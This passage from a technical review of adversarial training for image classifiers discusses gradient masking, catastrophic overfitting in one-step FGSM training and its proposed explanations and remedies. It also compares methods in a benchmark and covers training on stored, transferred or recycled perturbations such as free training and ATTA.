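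Tramèr and Boneh then trained a network on the worst of three kinds of perturbation for each image, using attacks of 40 to 100 steps. One kind limited the change to any single pixel, another the straight-line distance from the original image, and the third the sum of the changes. The network again used thresholds. Its accuracy was 75.7% under PGD with the straight-line limit, but fell to 56.0% under the best of several attacks with that limit, including one that doesn't use gradients. This time the masking affected an attack used in training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* also reports masked gradients in MNIST networks trained on several attacks, and links them to the same kind of filter.

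Training against the straight-line limit alone unexpectedly produced a network that withstood gradient-free attacks. Its training loss was higher than the threshold network's under the same PGD attack, so a masked solution with a lower loss was available, but training happened to reach a robust one. A multi-step attack can make the masked solution harder to reach without removing it.

Masking can also occur on colour photographs, with the same kind of limit in training and testing. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks with ten-step TRADES on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Two runs that differed only in their random seed gave the accuracies below, in percent. Square is a black-box attack that searches at random without gradients.

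| Run | Clean | Ten-step PGD | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53.6 | 24.4 | 24.3 | 20.3 |
| Masked | 55.9 | 28.7 | 12.2 | 10.4 |

Someone choosing between these networks by clean and PGD accuracy would pick the masked one, which is about half as robust under AutoAttack.

The problem depends strongly on the settings. Li, Liang and colleagues counted a run as masked if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square. They varied β, the weight on the divergence term. With batches of 256 images, all ten runs were masked at β = 1, seven of ten at β = 3, and none at the common choice of β = 6. On CIFAR-10, one of six runs was masked at β = 1 and none at the higher values. These rates may not apply to ordinary PGD training, which uses a different attack.

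In a masked run, accuracy on attacked training images sometimes rose above accuracy on clean ones, as it does with label leaking. The TRADES attack doesn't use the true label, however, and Li, Liang and colleagues attribute the effect to masking. They detect it by checking whether the attack has finished its work. If g is now the gradient at the attacked image, the quantity

ε‖g‖₁ − g · δ

estimates how much more loss the attacker could still gain within the budget. It is zero when every pixel that affects the loss is already at its limit in the harmful direction. In masked runs it jumped suddenly, while accuracy under PGD hardly changed.

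Some runs recovered on their own after an update that briefly lowered clean accuracy. Li, Liang and colleagues imitated such an update by adding random noise to the first ten batches of the next pass through the data whenever the quantity crossed a threshold. In the runs they treated, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%, about the same as in normal runs, while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 27.6% to 24.5%.

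## Sudden collapse when training uses a one-step attack

Training against a one-step attack can go well for many epochs (passes through the training data) and then fail within a few dozen weight updates. Accuracy under multi-step attacks drops to almost zero, while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high or jumps. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting. The name is a little misleading, because robust accuracy falls to zero on the training images as well as on new ones. The network ends up at the degenerate solution that Tramèr and colleagues had described.

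### A random start

Wong and colleagues wanted to know why a faster relative of PGD training withstood PGD when FGSM training did not. That method started each attack from the perturbation left over from the previous batch, and they suspected that any start other than the clean image would do. Their version of FGSM begins at a random point η, with each pixel's change chosen uniformly between −ε and ε, and takes one step of size α:

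δ = clip( η + α · sign(gradient of L at x + η) )

Tramèr and colleagues had also tried a random first move, but it changed every pixel by the same amount, up or down. When their two moves were equal in size, a pixel's total change was always −ε, 0 or ε, whereas here it can be any value between −ε and ε.

The table shows results for 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 (budgets and step sizes in this section are out of 255). The test attack was 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

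| Training attack | Step size α | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 8 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 8 | 86.0% | 42.4% |
| FGSM from a random point | 8 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| FGSM from a random point | 10 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM from a random point | 16 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step PGD | | 82.5% | 50.7% |

FGSM training took about 12 minutes and PGD training took 69. Wong and colleagues' own PGD network was 4.6 points more robust, so they overstated their method when they called it as effective as PGD training. FGSM training still produced real robustness. On small MNIST networks, an exact solver proved that 96.8% of images were safe at a budget of 0.1 (on pixels from 0 to 1) after FGSM training, and 96.7% after PGD training.

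They also found that collapsing runs can be partly rescued by checking PGD accuracy on a small batch during training and stopping when it drops sharply. With this check, FGSM started from the clean image reached 38.9% robust accuracy, but clean accuracy was only 71.1% because training had ended early.

### Why the random start helps, and where it stops helping

Wong and colleagues thought that the training examples had to cover the whole budget, including its interior. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tested this by running ten-step PGD and then pushing every pixel's change out to −ε or ε. Training on these perturbations gave 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD, so covering the interior doesn't seem necessary.

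Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. If clipping to the valid pixel range is ignored, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

√( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) )

With ε = 8 and α = 10, the typical perturbation size is about 7. With α = 16 it is 8, the same as for plain FGSM, and training collapsed at that step size in the table. Shorter perturbations help because FGSM uses a straight-line approximation of the loss, and the approximation's error grows roughly with the square of the distance. Andriushchenko and Flammarion then trained with plain FGSM using a step of 7 and no random start. With early stopping, this network reached 45.4%, compared with 45.6% with the random start and 36.4% for plain FGSM with a step of 8.

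The random start only raises the budget at which training fails. Without it, FGSM training worked up to ε = 6. With it, training worked up to ε = 9, but robust accuracy was 0% at ε = 10. At ε = 16, the random-start network reached only 22.2% robust accuracy even with early stopping, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD.

Perturbation length can't fully explain the collapse. N-FGSM, a later method, uses random noise from a range wider than the budget and doesn't clip the result. Its perturbations are longer than FGSM's, yet it usually avoids the collapse at ε = 8.

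### A penalty on misaligned gradients

FGSM finds the exact worst case if the pixel gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore measured the cosine between the gradient at the clean image and the gradient at a random point nearby, which they call gradient alignment. In one FGSM training run on CIFAR-10, the PGD loss never exceeded the FGSM loss by more than 5% on average until around epoch 23. PGD accuracy then fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, and gradient alignment fell sharply. They saw the same kind of failure in a network with a single convolutional layer, so it doesn't require depth.

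Their remedy, GradAlign, adds the misalignment to the training loss:

L(θ, x + δ, y) + λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

Here δ is the FGSM perturbation, η is a random point within the budget and ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The penalty in brackets is 0 when the two gradients point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. It ignores their lengths, so a steep loss adds no penalty as long as the gradient's direction stays the same. *SORA* uses λ = 0.2 for its GradAlign baseline.

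In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, GradAlign was the only fast method that never collapsed, and its robustness came close to that of ten-step PGD training. It also held up at ε = 16 in the later Fast-BAT comparison, but it collapsed in all three runs at the same ε in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In those runs, the best checkpoints averaged 33.1% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack, and the final ones averaged 0%. GradAlign's protection evidently depends on the training settings.

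GradAlign is also slow, because its penalty contains pixel gradients and the weight update must differentiate through them again. Niu, Zhang and colleagues found in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) that comparing the network's output scores at the two points, instead of the gradients, halved the training time and gave better results. They could then drop the comparison and just add noise to the training images.

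### The collapse batch by batch

Training logs usually record accuracy once per epoch, which is too coarse to show how the collapse unfolds. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained an 18-layer network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and ε = 8, saving the weights every 100 batches. Pan also saved a running average of the weights, θ̄, which the program updates after every batch:

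θ̄ ← 0.9995 · θ̄ + 0.0005 · θ

Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. In checkpoints saved every 25 batches, the steep part of the fall lasted 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch.

Over the 100 batches after the last checkpoint before the collapse, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack, FGSM, and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the two directions were now perpendicular. With the averaged weights, PGD accuracy stayed between 44% and 46%, and the cosine stayed between 0.75 and 0.83.

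The collapse had some warning at this finer scale, with the cosine falling from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy dropped. Images the network had classified with the smallest margins tended to become vulnerable first. After the collapse, PGD with only three small steps still measured 86% accuracy, so a short multi-step test can miss the failure.

Pan then examined the straight path from the averaged weights to the current ones,

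θ(a) = θ̄ + a · (θ − θ̄), with a running from 0 to 1

and recomputed the training attack at each point. For 12 pairs of checkpoints around the collapse, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path. On the paths that ended at collapsed weights, PGD accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value. The worst-case loss and the attack's shortfall evidently rise together, so the difference between them, which is the training loss, barely moves.

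### Do the weights drift, or does training push them?

Pan's explanation starts from this flatness. If the training loss barely changes in some direction, gradient descent barely moves the weights along it. Noise from the random choice of batches can then carry the weights far in that direction, with nothing to bring them back. Averaging the weights over many batches cancels most of this random movement, so the averaged model should stay robust for longer.

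The flat path is good evidence that the training loss doesn't distinguish robust weights from collapsed ones, but weaker evidence that the weights drifted from one to the other. Three runs with different random seeds all collapsed between epochs 19 and 21, which is rather regular for a random walk. Pan also concedes that in plain FGSM training, the method used for these measurements, the drift has a steady bias that eventually shifts the averaged weights too. It is also unsurprising that the averaged weights survived for 100 batches, since weights from the last 100 batches make up only 5% of the average. Better evidence for drift is that in 7 of 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from an earlier benchmark, the averaged weights did not collapse within 100 epochs.

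The loss may also be less flat than 7.5% suggests. Training used label smoothing of 0.4, which keeps the loss above roughly 1.5 even for a perfect fit, and a uniform guess among ten labels gives a loss of 2.3. If Pan's measured loss includes the smoothing, a 7.5% change is about a sixth of the range between those two values.

### Resetting to the averaged weights

If the averaged weights θ̄ are still robust when the current weights θ collapse, training can resume from θ̄. With Pan's rule, the program measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images after each epoch. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, the program replaces θ with θ̄ and continues training. Resets must be at least three epochs apart, and there can be at most five.

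The threshold is set in the gap between healthy runs, which never dipped by more than 6.5 points, and collapses, whose first bad epoch always dipped by at least 9.6. The timing of the reset matters a great deal. On one seed, a threshold of 8 led to 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a threshold of 10 triggered the reset one epoch later, after the average had deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.9%. Resetting the same seed at a fixed epoch, without a detector, gave 50.0%, so the recovery comes from returning to the average.

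The reset doesn't fix plain FGSM training. With it, accuracy under AutoAttack was 38.3%, about the same as for the averaged weights of an FGSM run without a reset. When Pan removed the limits on resetting, the rule reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs, each time to an average that was itself getting worse. Pan therefore combined the reset with a different training loss, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images and needs three forward passes per batch. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs with this loss collapsed to about 7.5% without the reset, while all four finished between 50.2% and 50.6% with it.

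That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reset was triggered in only one of the four runs. Another seed had collapsed without the reset rule and did well with it, even though the rule never triggered a reset. Pan notes that adding measurements to the code changes the random numbers and therefore which seeds collapse, so this run may have been lucky. The rule could not have caught that seed's original collapse, because accuracy on the held-out images stayed at 59% while test accuracy under 50-step PGD fell to 26%. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

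### Perturbed examples whose loss falls

Other explanations focus on the images or the network's features instead of its weights. Lin, Yu and Liu (2024), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, study abnormal adversarial examples, which are perturbed images for which the FGSM step lowered the loss instead of raising it. The perturbed input in the earlier one-number example was abnormal because the loss fell from 0.10 to 0.02.

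Lin and colleagues trained with a random start and ε = 16. A few abnormal examples were present from early on. Their number rose 19-fold in epoch 9, when the collapse began, and by epoch 10 it was about 66 times its earlier level. During epoch 9, robust accuracy fell from its peak to nearly zero in 18 batches. They propose a vicious circle in which training on abnormal examples distorts the classifier, which then produces more of them.

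If this is right, leaving abnormal examples out of training should slow the collapse. It did, but didn't prevent it, so these examples seem to speed up a collapse that something else starts. The researchers' remedy, AAER, keeps the abnormal examples and adds a penalty that grows with their number, with the drop in their loss, and with how much more their output scores change than those of normal examples. Lin's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, adds that the network comes to depend on "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which small changes to the weights during training can disrupt.

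### A trigger for the correct label

Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a trigger pattern to some training images so that the network learns to give a chosen label whenever the pattern appears. An FGSM perturbation could act as a trigger for the correct label, much as in label leaking. If so, a collapsed network should classify FGSM examples at least as accurately as clean images, and making the perturbations within each class less alike should prevent the collapse.

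The first prediction holds in some cases. One collapsed network scored 39.4% on clean CIFAR-100 test images and 47.4% on FGSM examples, but on CIFAR-10 the FGSM score was slightly lower than the clean one. For the second, Zhao and colleagues added a penalty on perturbations that resemble the average for their class. With ε = 16, this raised final accuracy under ten-step PGD from 0% to 34.0%. It isn't clear how the penalty works, since the published formula depends on the weights only through gradient signs, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere.

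Zhao and colleagues' direct measurements fit the idea of a trigger less well. The perturbations for different classes were distinct in a healthy network but overlapped completely after the collapse, which is the opposite of what a strong trigger would produce. They infer that the trigger is only a small part of the perturbation.

The comparison led to useful repairs. One epoch of fine-tuning all the weights on clean images restored robustness, and three random-start runs treated this way ended with an average of 34.4% under ten-step PGD. Zhao and colleagues warn that the collapse tends to return after such repairs. They also noticed that collapsed networks contain weights far from their layer's average. Penalising these outliers kept all three runs stable and gave 36.2%, while ordinary weight decay failed.

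### Forgotten features shared between classes

In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) look at features that several classes share, such as wheels on cars and trucks. A wheel helps rule out a frog, but it also raises the score for "truck" on a picture of a car. They argue that once the training loss is low, the network can reduce the loss further by dropping such features, but that doing so makes the network less robust on new images.

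This is measured by listing how much each feature contributes to a class's score, comparing the lists for every pair of classes by their cosine, and adding up the positive cosines. In multi-step training with ε = 8, the total was 25.6 at the most robust checkpoint and 9.0 at the last, after robust overfitting. In a one-step run, it fell to 2.1 after the collapse.

If this explanation is right, reliance on shared features should start falling before robustness does. Wei and colleagues report only three checkpoints for the one-step run, too few to check which falls first. Networks with no adversarial training also score low on this measure, so 2.1 may be a typical score for any network that has lost its robustness. The explanation also doesn't account for why forgetting takes dozens of epochs in multi-step training but only a few dozen batches in one-step training.

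### Where the explanations conflict

Much of this describes one event at different levels. A perturbation that works as a trigger for the correct label lowers the loss, which is what defines an abnormal example, and a network that relies on triggers has less need of shared features. *Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) adds more direct evidence. Its experiments could prevent the collapse by penalising differences between the network's internal activations on clean and perturbed images, or cause it by encouraging those differences. That fits the idea that perturbed inputs take a separate route through the network, as well as Pan's choice of a loss that ties the clean and perturbed outputs together.

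The explanations disagree about whether training pushes the weights towards collapse. In Pan's, the weights drift there without a push, whereas in the other three the network lowers its training loss by becoming less robust. Lin and colleagues delayed collapse by removing abnormal examples, which is evidence for a push, as is the steady bias Pan found in plain FGSM training. Measuring the gradient along the weights' actual path during those 100 batches would help to settle the question, because a straight line between two checkpoints may miss slopes along that path.

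Zhao and colleagues and Pan also disagree about where in the network the damage lies. Zhao and colleagues suspect a small number of outlying weights. Pan restored healthy values to the parts of the network that had changed most, but PGD accuracy rose only from 4% to 13%, compared with 41% before the collapse. Pan concludes that the damage is spread throughout the network. The two experiments used different budgets, so both conclusions could be right.

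### Remedies compared under the same conditions

Papers on fast adversarial training often use different networks and schedules, which makes their scores hard to compare. For *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty methods and trained each with three seeds for 100 epochs, with ε = 8 and no extra data. The table gives average percent accuracy under AutoAttack, and training time on CIFAR-10. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. The figures for Pan's method, and for AAER on Tiny-ImageNet, come from Pan's later paper, which follows the same protocol.

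| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3 | 16.6 | 14.9 | 33 |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1 | 21.4 | 16.3 | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8 | 24.9 | 18.8 | 32 |
| AAER | 47.4 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 31 |
| GradAlign | 48.0 | 25.4 | 17.9 | 94 |
| NuAT | 50.1 | 14.4 | 10.2 | 49 |
| LIET | 50.0 | 26.6 | 19.9 | 43 |
| Pan's loss with resets | 50.5 | 27.2 | 20.5 | 63 |
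| PGD | 44.3 | 21.4 | 17.0 | 116 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5 | 26.9 | 19.8 | 117 |

Plain FGSM scores well above zero even though it collapses around epoch 20, because the benchmark averages the weights and keeps the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images. The scores therefore measure the selected checkpoint from each run, which may be much better than the final weights.

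Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or beat standard PGD training. Most of the one-step methods' advantage over plain PGD disappears once PGD also uses averaged weights, which add 6 points on CIFAR-10. LIET, which removes label information during training, is about as robust as PGD with averaged weights on all three datasets and takes well under half the time. Its success mildly supports the trigger explanation.

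GradAlign is hard to recommend on these figures. N-FGSM does almost as well on the two CIFAR datasets in a third of the time, and on Tiny-ImageNet GradAlign took ten hours, longer than PGD, and was less robust than N-FGSM. NuAT, which penalises a matrix norm of the difference between clean and perturbed outputs, is excellent on CIFAR-10 but poor on the other datasets. AAER's standard deviation on Tiny-ImageNet was 11.7 points, larger than its average, which suggests that only some of its runs collapsed.

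Pan's method scores best among the fast methods, but its resets were never triggered in the main runs on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet. Its lead on those two datasets comes from the training loss, whose penalty weights Pan tuned separately for each dataset.

### Choosing the step from the curvature

The benchmark does not include *SORA*, which adjusts the size of the attack step during training. The method was motivated by an odd pattern in a collapsed network trained at ε = 8. FGSM with a step of 2 sharply lowered accuracy, while a step of 6 had much less effect. The network had learned to resist perturbations of particular sizes, which *SORA* calls epsilon overfitting.

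A one-step attack can overshoot the highest point of the loss, and a second gradient shows by how much. Let g be the pixel gradient where the attack starts, p its sign, and g′ the gradient after a step of size α along p. The slope along p is ‖g‖₁ (the sum of the absolute pixel gradients) at the start and p · g′ at the end. If the loss is quadratic along this line, the slope changes at a constant rate and, if it is falling, reaches zero at

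α* = α / ( 1 − p · g′ / ‖g‖₁ )

If a step of 8 halves the slope, the best step is 16. If it reverses the slope completely, the best step is 4.

The attack uses curvature, so it is second-order, but it needs almost no extra computation. The weight update already runs a backward pass on the perturbed image, and continuing that pass to the pixels gives g′. In practice, *SORA* replaces the α on the right-hand side with a constant of about 5, uses a running average of the slope ratio from earlier batches, and caps α* at 2ε. It then picks each pixel's step at random between 0 and α*.

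The cosine between g and g′ also gives early warning of collapse. In one FGSM run, it began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly diverged.

On CIFAR-10, α* stayed at its cap almost throughout, so the curvature estimate had little effect. It mattered more on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset on which many fast methods fail. *SORA* reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack there, while N-FGSM and AAER both reached 1.9%. The gap was much smaller on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where *SORA* reached 18.6%, N-FGSM 15.5% and AAER 17.2%. The earlier methods used the best settings from their own papers, which could put them at a disadvantage on new data. However, a search for better settings found none that worked on PathMNIST without a large loss elsewhere.

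On PathMNIST, removing the adaptive step cut accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%. Removing the random choice of step for each pixel cut it only to 45.4%, so the benefit there seems to come almost entirely from choosing a suitable step size rather than from varying it between pixels.

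## Attacks computed from other or older weights

To see how much adversarial training depends on attacking the current weights, researchers can instead train on perturbations from a stored set, from other networks or from slightly older versions of the same network. In each case, the important test is a new attack computed against the final weights.

### Training on stored examples

The simplest alternative is to attack a finished classifier once, store the results and retrain on them, as *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) does.

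In *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations*, Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues (2024) used stored adversarial examples to retrain a classifier that detects breast cancer in images. Accuracy on clean images fell only slightly, from 85.1% to 84.3%, and the retrained classifier resisted 90% of the known adversarial examples. But the researchers could easily make new ones that fooled it, and they call adversarial training a "never-ending defense". That description is too broad, because they trained only on stored examples. They also retrained only the last layers of the network and give no error rate for the new attacks.

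In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) tested a retrained network against a new attack computed from its own weights. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes a network's answer on most images. With a budget of 10 out of 255, one pattern worked on 93.7% of ImageNet test images for the VGG-F network. They stored ten patterns and trained the network for five more epochs, adding a pattern to each image with probability one half. A new universal perturbation, computed from the retrained network, still worked on 76.2% of images. When they computed ten more patterns from that network and repeated the procedure, the figure was 80.0%. Refreshing the stored set once every five epochs was evidently not enough to stop new universal perturbations from working on most images. An attacker who can choose a separate perturbation for each image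 would probably succeed more often.

*Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) gives the clearest comparison. Its classifiers predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the attacker can change six numerical fields, such as age and hours worked. The paper reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, which is 50% for guessing. At an attack budget of 0.2 standard deviations, logistic regression had 72.5% balanced accuracy under attack when new attacks were computed throughout training, but 40.4% when training used stored ones. In the main experiments, logistic regression with no adversarial training had 64.1% at the larger budget of 0.3, so training on stored attacks was worse than no adversarial training if the set-ups are comparable.

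A linear classifier can fail this badly because stored perturbations shift each class by a fixed amount, which new weights can use to identify the label, much as in label leaking. An attack computed from the new weights then reverses the shift. When training recomputes the attack after every update, the shift always opposes the current weights, so the classifier cannot use it to identify the label.

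For classifiers in general, write δ₀ for an image's stored perturbation and φ(θ) for its worst-case loss. At any weights,

L(θ, x + δ₀, y) ≤ φ(θ)

At the old weights, a good attack produces examples whose loss is close to the worst-case loss. Retraining on these fixed examples lowers only their loss, which can approach zero while the worst-case loss stays high.

*DeepFool* (2015) introduced an attack that looks for the smallest change to an image that alters its predicted label. It reports that fine-tuning networks on adversarial examples for one extra epoch made them clearly more robust. Enlarging the perturbations made MNIST networks less robust, possibly because the larger changes turned some digits into others.

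### Borrowing attacks from other networks

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* describes a method that mixes attacks on the current weights with attacks on other, fixed networks. For each batch, the program picks one source at random, either the network in training or one of the fixed ones, and perturbs half of the images with a one-step attack on that source. It can compute the fixed networks' perturbations in advance, so with n sources only about one batch in n needs a new attack gradient.

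The aim is to prevent the network from weakening its own training attack. A perturbation computed from a fixed network does not depend on θ, so an update can lower the loss on the perturbed image only by classifying that image better. But the perturbation may be far from the worst case because, like a stored example, it may miss whatever the current network is most vulnerable to. Tramèr and colleagues therefore aimed mainly to resist transfer attacks, and proved an error bound for future transfer attacks that are not much stronger, on average, than those used in training.

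They trained the same two ImageNet designs, Inception v3 and IRv2, and tested them with 20 transfer attacks computed on networks not used in training. The table gives error rates in percent at a budget of 16. The last column is the rate under the most successful transfer attack.

| Network | Sources of training attacks | Clean | One-step attack on own weights | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
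| v3 | None | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| v3 | Own weights | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| v3 | Own weights and two fixed networks | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| v3 | Own weights and three fixed networks | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| IRv2 | None | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
| IRv2 | Own weights | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| IRv2 | Own weights and two fixed networks | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

When IRv2 was trained only on attacks computed from its own weights, the worst transfer attack raised its error rate 14.7 percentage points above the clean rate. After ensemble training, the increase was 6.8 points. Adding a third fixed network hardly helped v3 against transfer attacks, and it raised the error rate under the one-step attack on v3's own weights by 13.3 points. With three fixed networks, only a quarter of the training attacks came from v3.

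Gradient masking also became milder. Training v3 only on its own attacks had reduced the one-step attack's loss from 19% to 7% of the multi-step attack's loss. When training also included attacks from two fixed networks, the share was 13%, and with three it was 18%.

IRv2 with ensemble training came first among 70 entries in the first round of a 2017 competition between attacks and defences, with an average accuracy of 95.3% on deliberately easy images. Tramèr and colleagues published the network's weights after that round, so entrants could then attack it directly. The eventual winner used a different method and also averaged 95.3%, but some attacks reduced the winner's accuracy to 11.8%. A defence that randomly altered each image before passing it to the published network was at least 53.6% accurate under every submitted attack.

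Mądry and colleagues object that ensemble training does not protect a network whose weights the attacker knows, because PGD reliably finds adversarial examples for it. Tramèr and colleagues likewise report that, under multi-step attacks on their own weights, ensemble-trained networks had error rates similar to those of the network trained only on its own one-step attacks. That network had almost no robustness to multi-step attacks.

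A test by Mądry and colleagues on their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network suggests why ordinary networks make poor sources of training attacks. The network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Under seven-step PGD at a budget of 8, its accuracy was 50.0% when they computed the attack from its own weights, 64.2% when they used a separately trained copy and 86.0% when they used a copy with ordinary training. Attacks from an ordinary network hardly affect a network that is already robust, so training on them can improve it very little.

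The perturbations could also come from a generator, a second network that learns to produce them while the classifier learns to resist them. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) alternately updates each network against the current state of the other, but its classification tests use only two-dimensional geometric data. Tramèr and colleagues warn that either network may become too strong for the other, which would bring back the degenerate solution in another form. A generator also has to work for every image in the dataset, which is difficult on ImageNet.

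### One backward pass for both updates

Slightly old weights are a more promising source of attacks, because using them can save most of the computation. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) use the fact that one backward pass can give the gradients with respect to both the weights and the pixels, which standard adversarial training computes in separate passes. "Free" training uses both gradients from every pass, and trains on each batch m times in a row so that the perturbation can build up over those repeats.

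```
δ ← 0
for each batch of images x with labels y:
    repeat m times:
        run one forward and one backward pass on L(θ, x + δ, y)
        h ← gradient with respect to θ
        g ← gradient with respect to the pixels
        θ ← θ − η · h
        δ ← clip δ + ε · sign(g) to the range −ε to ε
```

The program computes the gradient g with the weights from before the update but uses the resulting perturbation after the update, so the attack is always one update behind. Dividing the number of epochs by m keeps the total number of passes the same as in ordinary training.

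Free training starts each new batch with the perturbation left over from the previous one, although the images are different. This prompted Wong and colleagues to try random starts. *SORA* mentions universal perturbations when describing free training, and these may explain why a leftover perturbation might be useful on new images. Even if it is not, each step has size ε, so two steps are enough to move a pixel from one limit to the other.

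The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8, with accuracy in percent.

| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0 | 0.0 | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.5 | 33.9 | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.8 | 41.2 | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0 | 46.8 | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.9 | 46.3 | 785 |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.3 | 45.8 | 5,418 |

Free training with eight repeats gave about the same robustness as seven-step PGD training in a seventh of the time, with slightly lower clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, its clean and robust accuracy were both higher, at 62.1% and 25.9% compared with 59.9% and 22.8%. Repeating batches accounts for some of the loss in clean accuracy, since clean accuracy also fell when Shafahi and colleagues repeated batches in ordinary training, and fell drastically with many repeats.

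On ImageNet, free training took about two days on four graphics processors and reached 43.4% accuracy under 100-step PGD at a budget of 2. At a budget of 4, it reached 60.2% on clean images and 31.8% under attack. Training with two-step PGD was more accurate, at 64.1% and 36.3%, but took 3.5 times as long.

Batch normalisation can also cause problems. *Fast AdvProp* (2022), a method that trains on both clean and adversarial images, became unstable when it recycled gradients in the simplest way, possibly because it computed attacks with the running averages but trained with the statistics of each batch. When it used batch statistics for both, training accuracy became implausibly high, apparently because information about the labels leaked between images in the same batch.

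Free training is still used. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), which studies how robust models can be sources of attacks, trains its models with it, and *SORA* uses free training with m = 8 as a baseline.

### Carrying perturbations from one epoch to the next

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, allow a longer delay. They attacked saved copies of a network from three consecutive epochs and tested the resulting examples on the network from the following epoch. They compared the errors and loss that the examples caused on the older and newer networks, and all the ratios were above 0.93. Examples from networks trained separately with other random seeds transferred less well.

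Their method, ATTA, therefore stores each image's perturbation and improves it the next time the image comes up.

1. Give every training image a small random perturbation and store it.
2. When an image comes up, apply the same random crop and flip to the clean image and its stored perturbed version.
3. Starting from the perturbed version, take K attack steps using the current weights, staying within the budget around the clean image.
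4. Update the weights on the result.
5. Undo the crop and flip, and store the new perturbation.
6. Every ten epochs on CIFAR-10, discard the stored perturbations and start again from small random ones.

The steps add up across epochs. After ten epochs on CIFAR-10, an attack with one step per epoch reached the same loss as a fresh 12-step PGD attack.

Zheng and colleagues also compared ATTA with YOPO ("you only propagate once"), another method that avoids full gradient computations. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that pixels affect the loss only through the output of the network's first layer. YOPO stores the gradient with respect to that output and reuses it for several attack steps, so each of those steps recomputes only the first layer.

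The table shows accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8.

| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step PGD | 93.2 | 22.3 | 435 |
| Ten-step PGD | 87.5 | 47.1 | 2,027 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.5 | 47.7 | 640 |
| YOPO | 86.4 | 48.2 | 335 |
| ATTA, one step | 85.7 | 51.0 | 134 |
| ATTA, three steps | 85.4 | 52.6 | 267 |
| ATTA, ten steps | 83.8 | 54.3 | 690 |

Training with one-step ATTA was 15 times as fast as with ten-step PGD and produced a more robust classifier. Not all of the speedup comes from reusing perturbations. One-step ATTA computes as many attack gradients per batch as one-step PGD but finished in less than a third of the time, so its runs must have been shorter or its code faster. ATTA training lasted only 40 epochs, which may also have reduced robust overfitting. Reusing perturbations still seems to matter a lot. On MNIST, one-step PGD training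 gave 15.8% robust accuracy in 226 seconds, one-step ATTA gave 96.3% in 297 seconds, and 40-step PGD gave 96.2% in 3,933 seconds.

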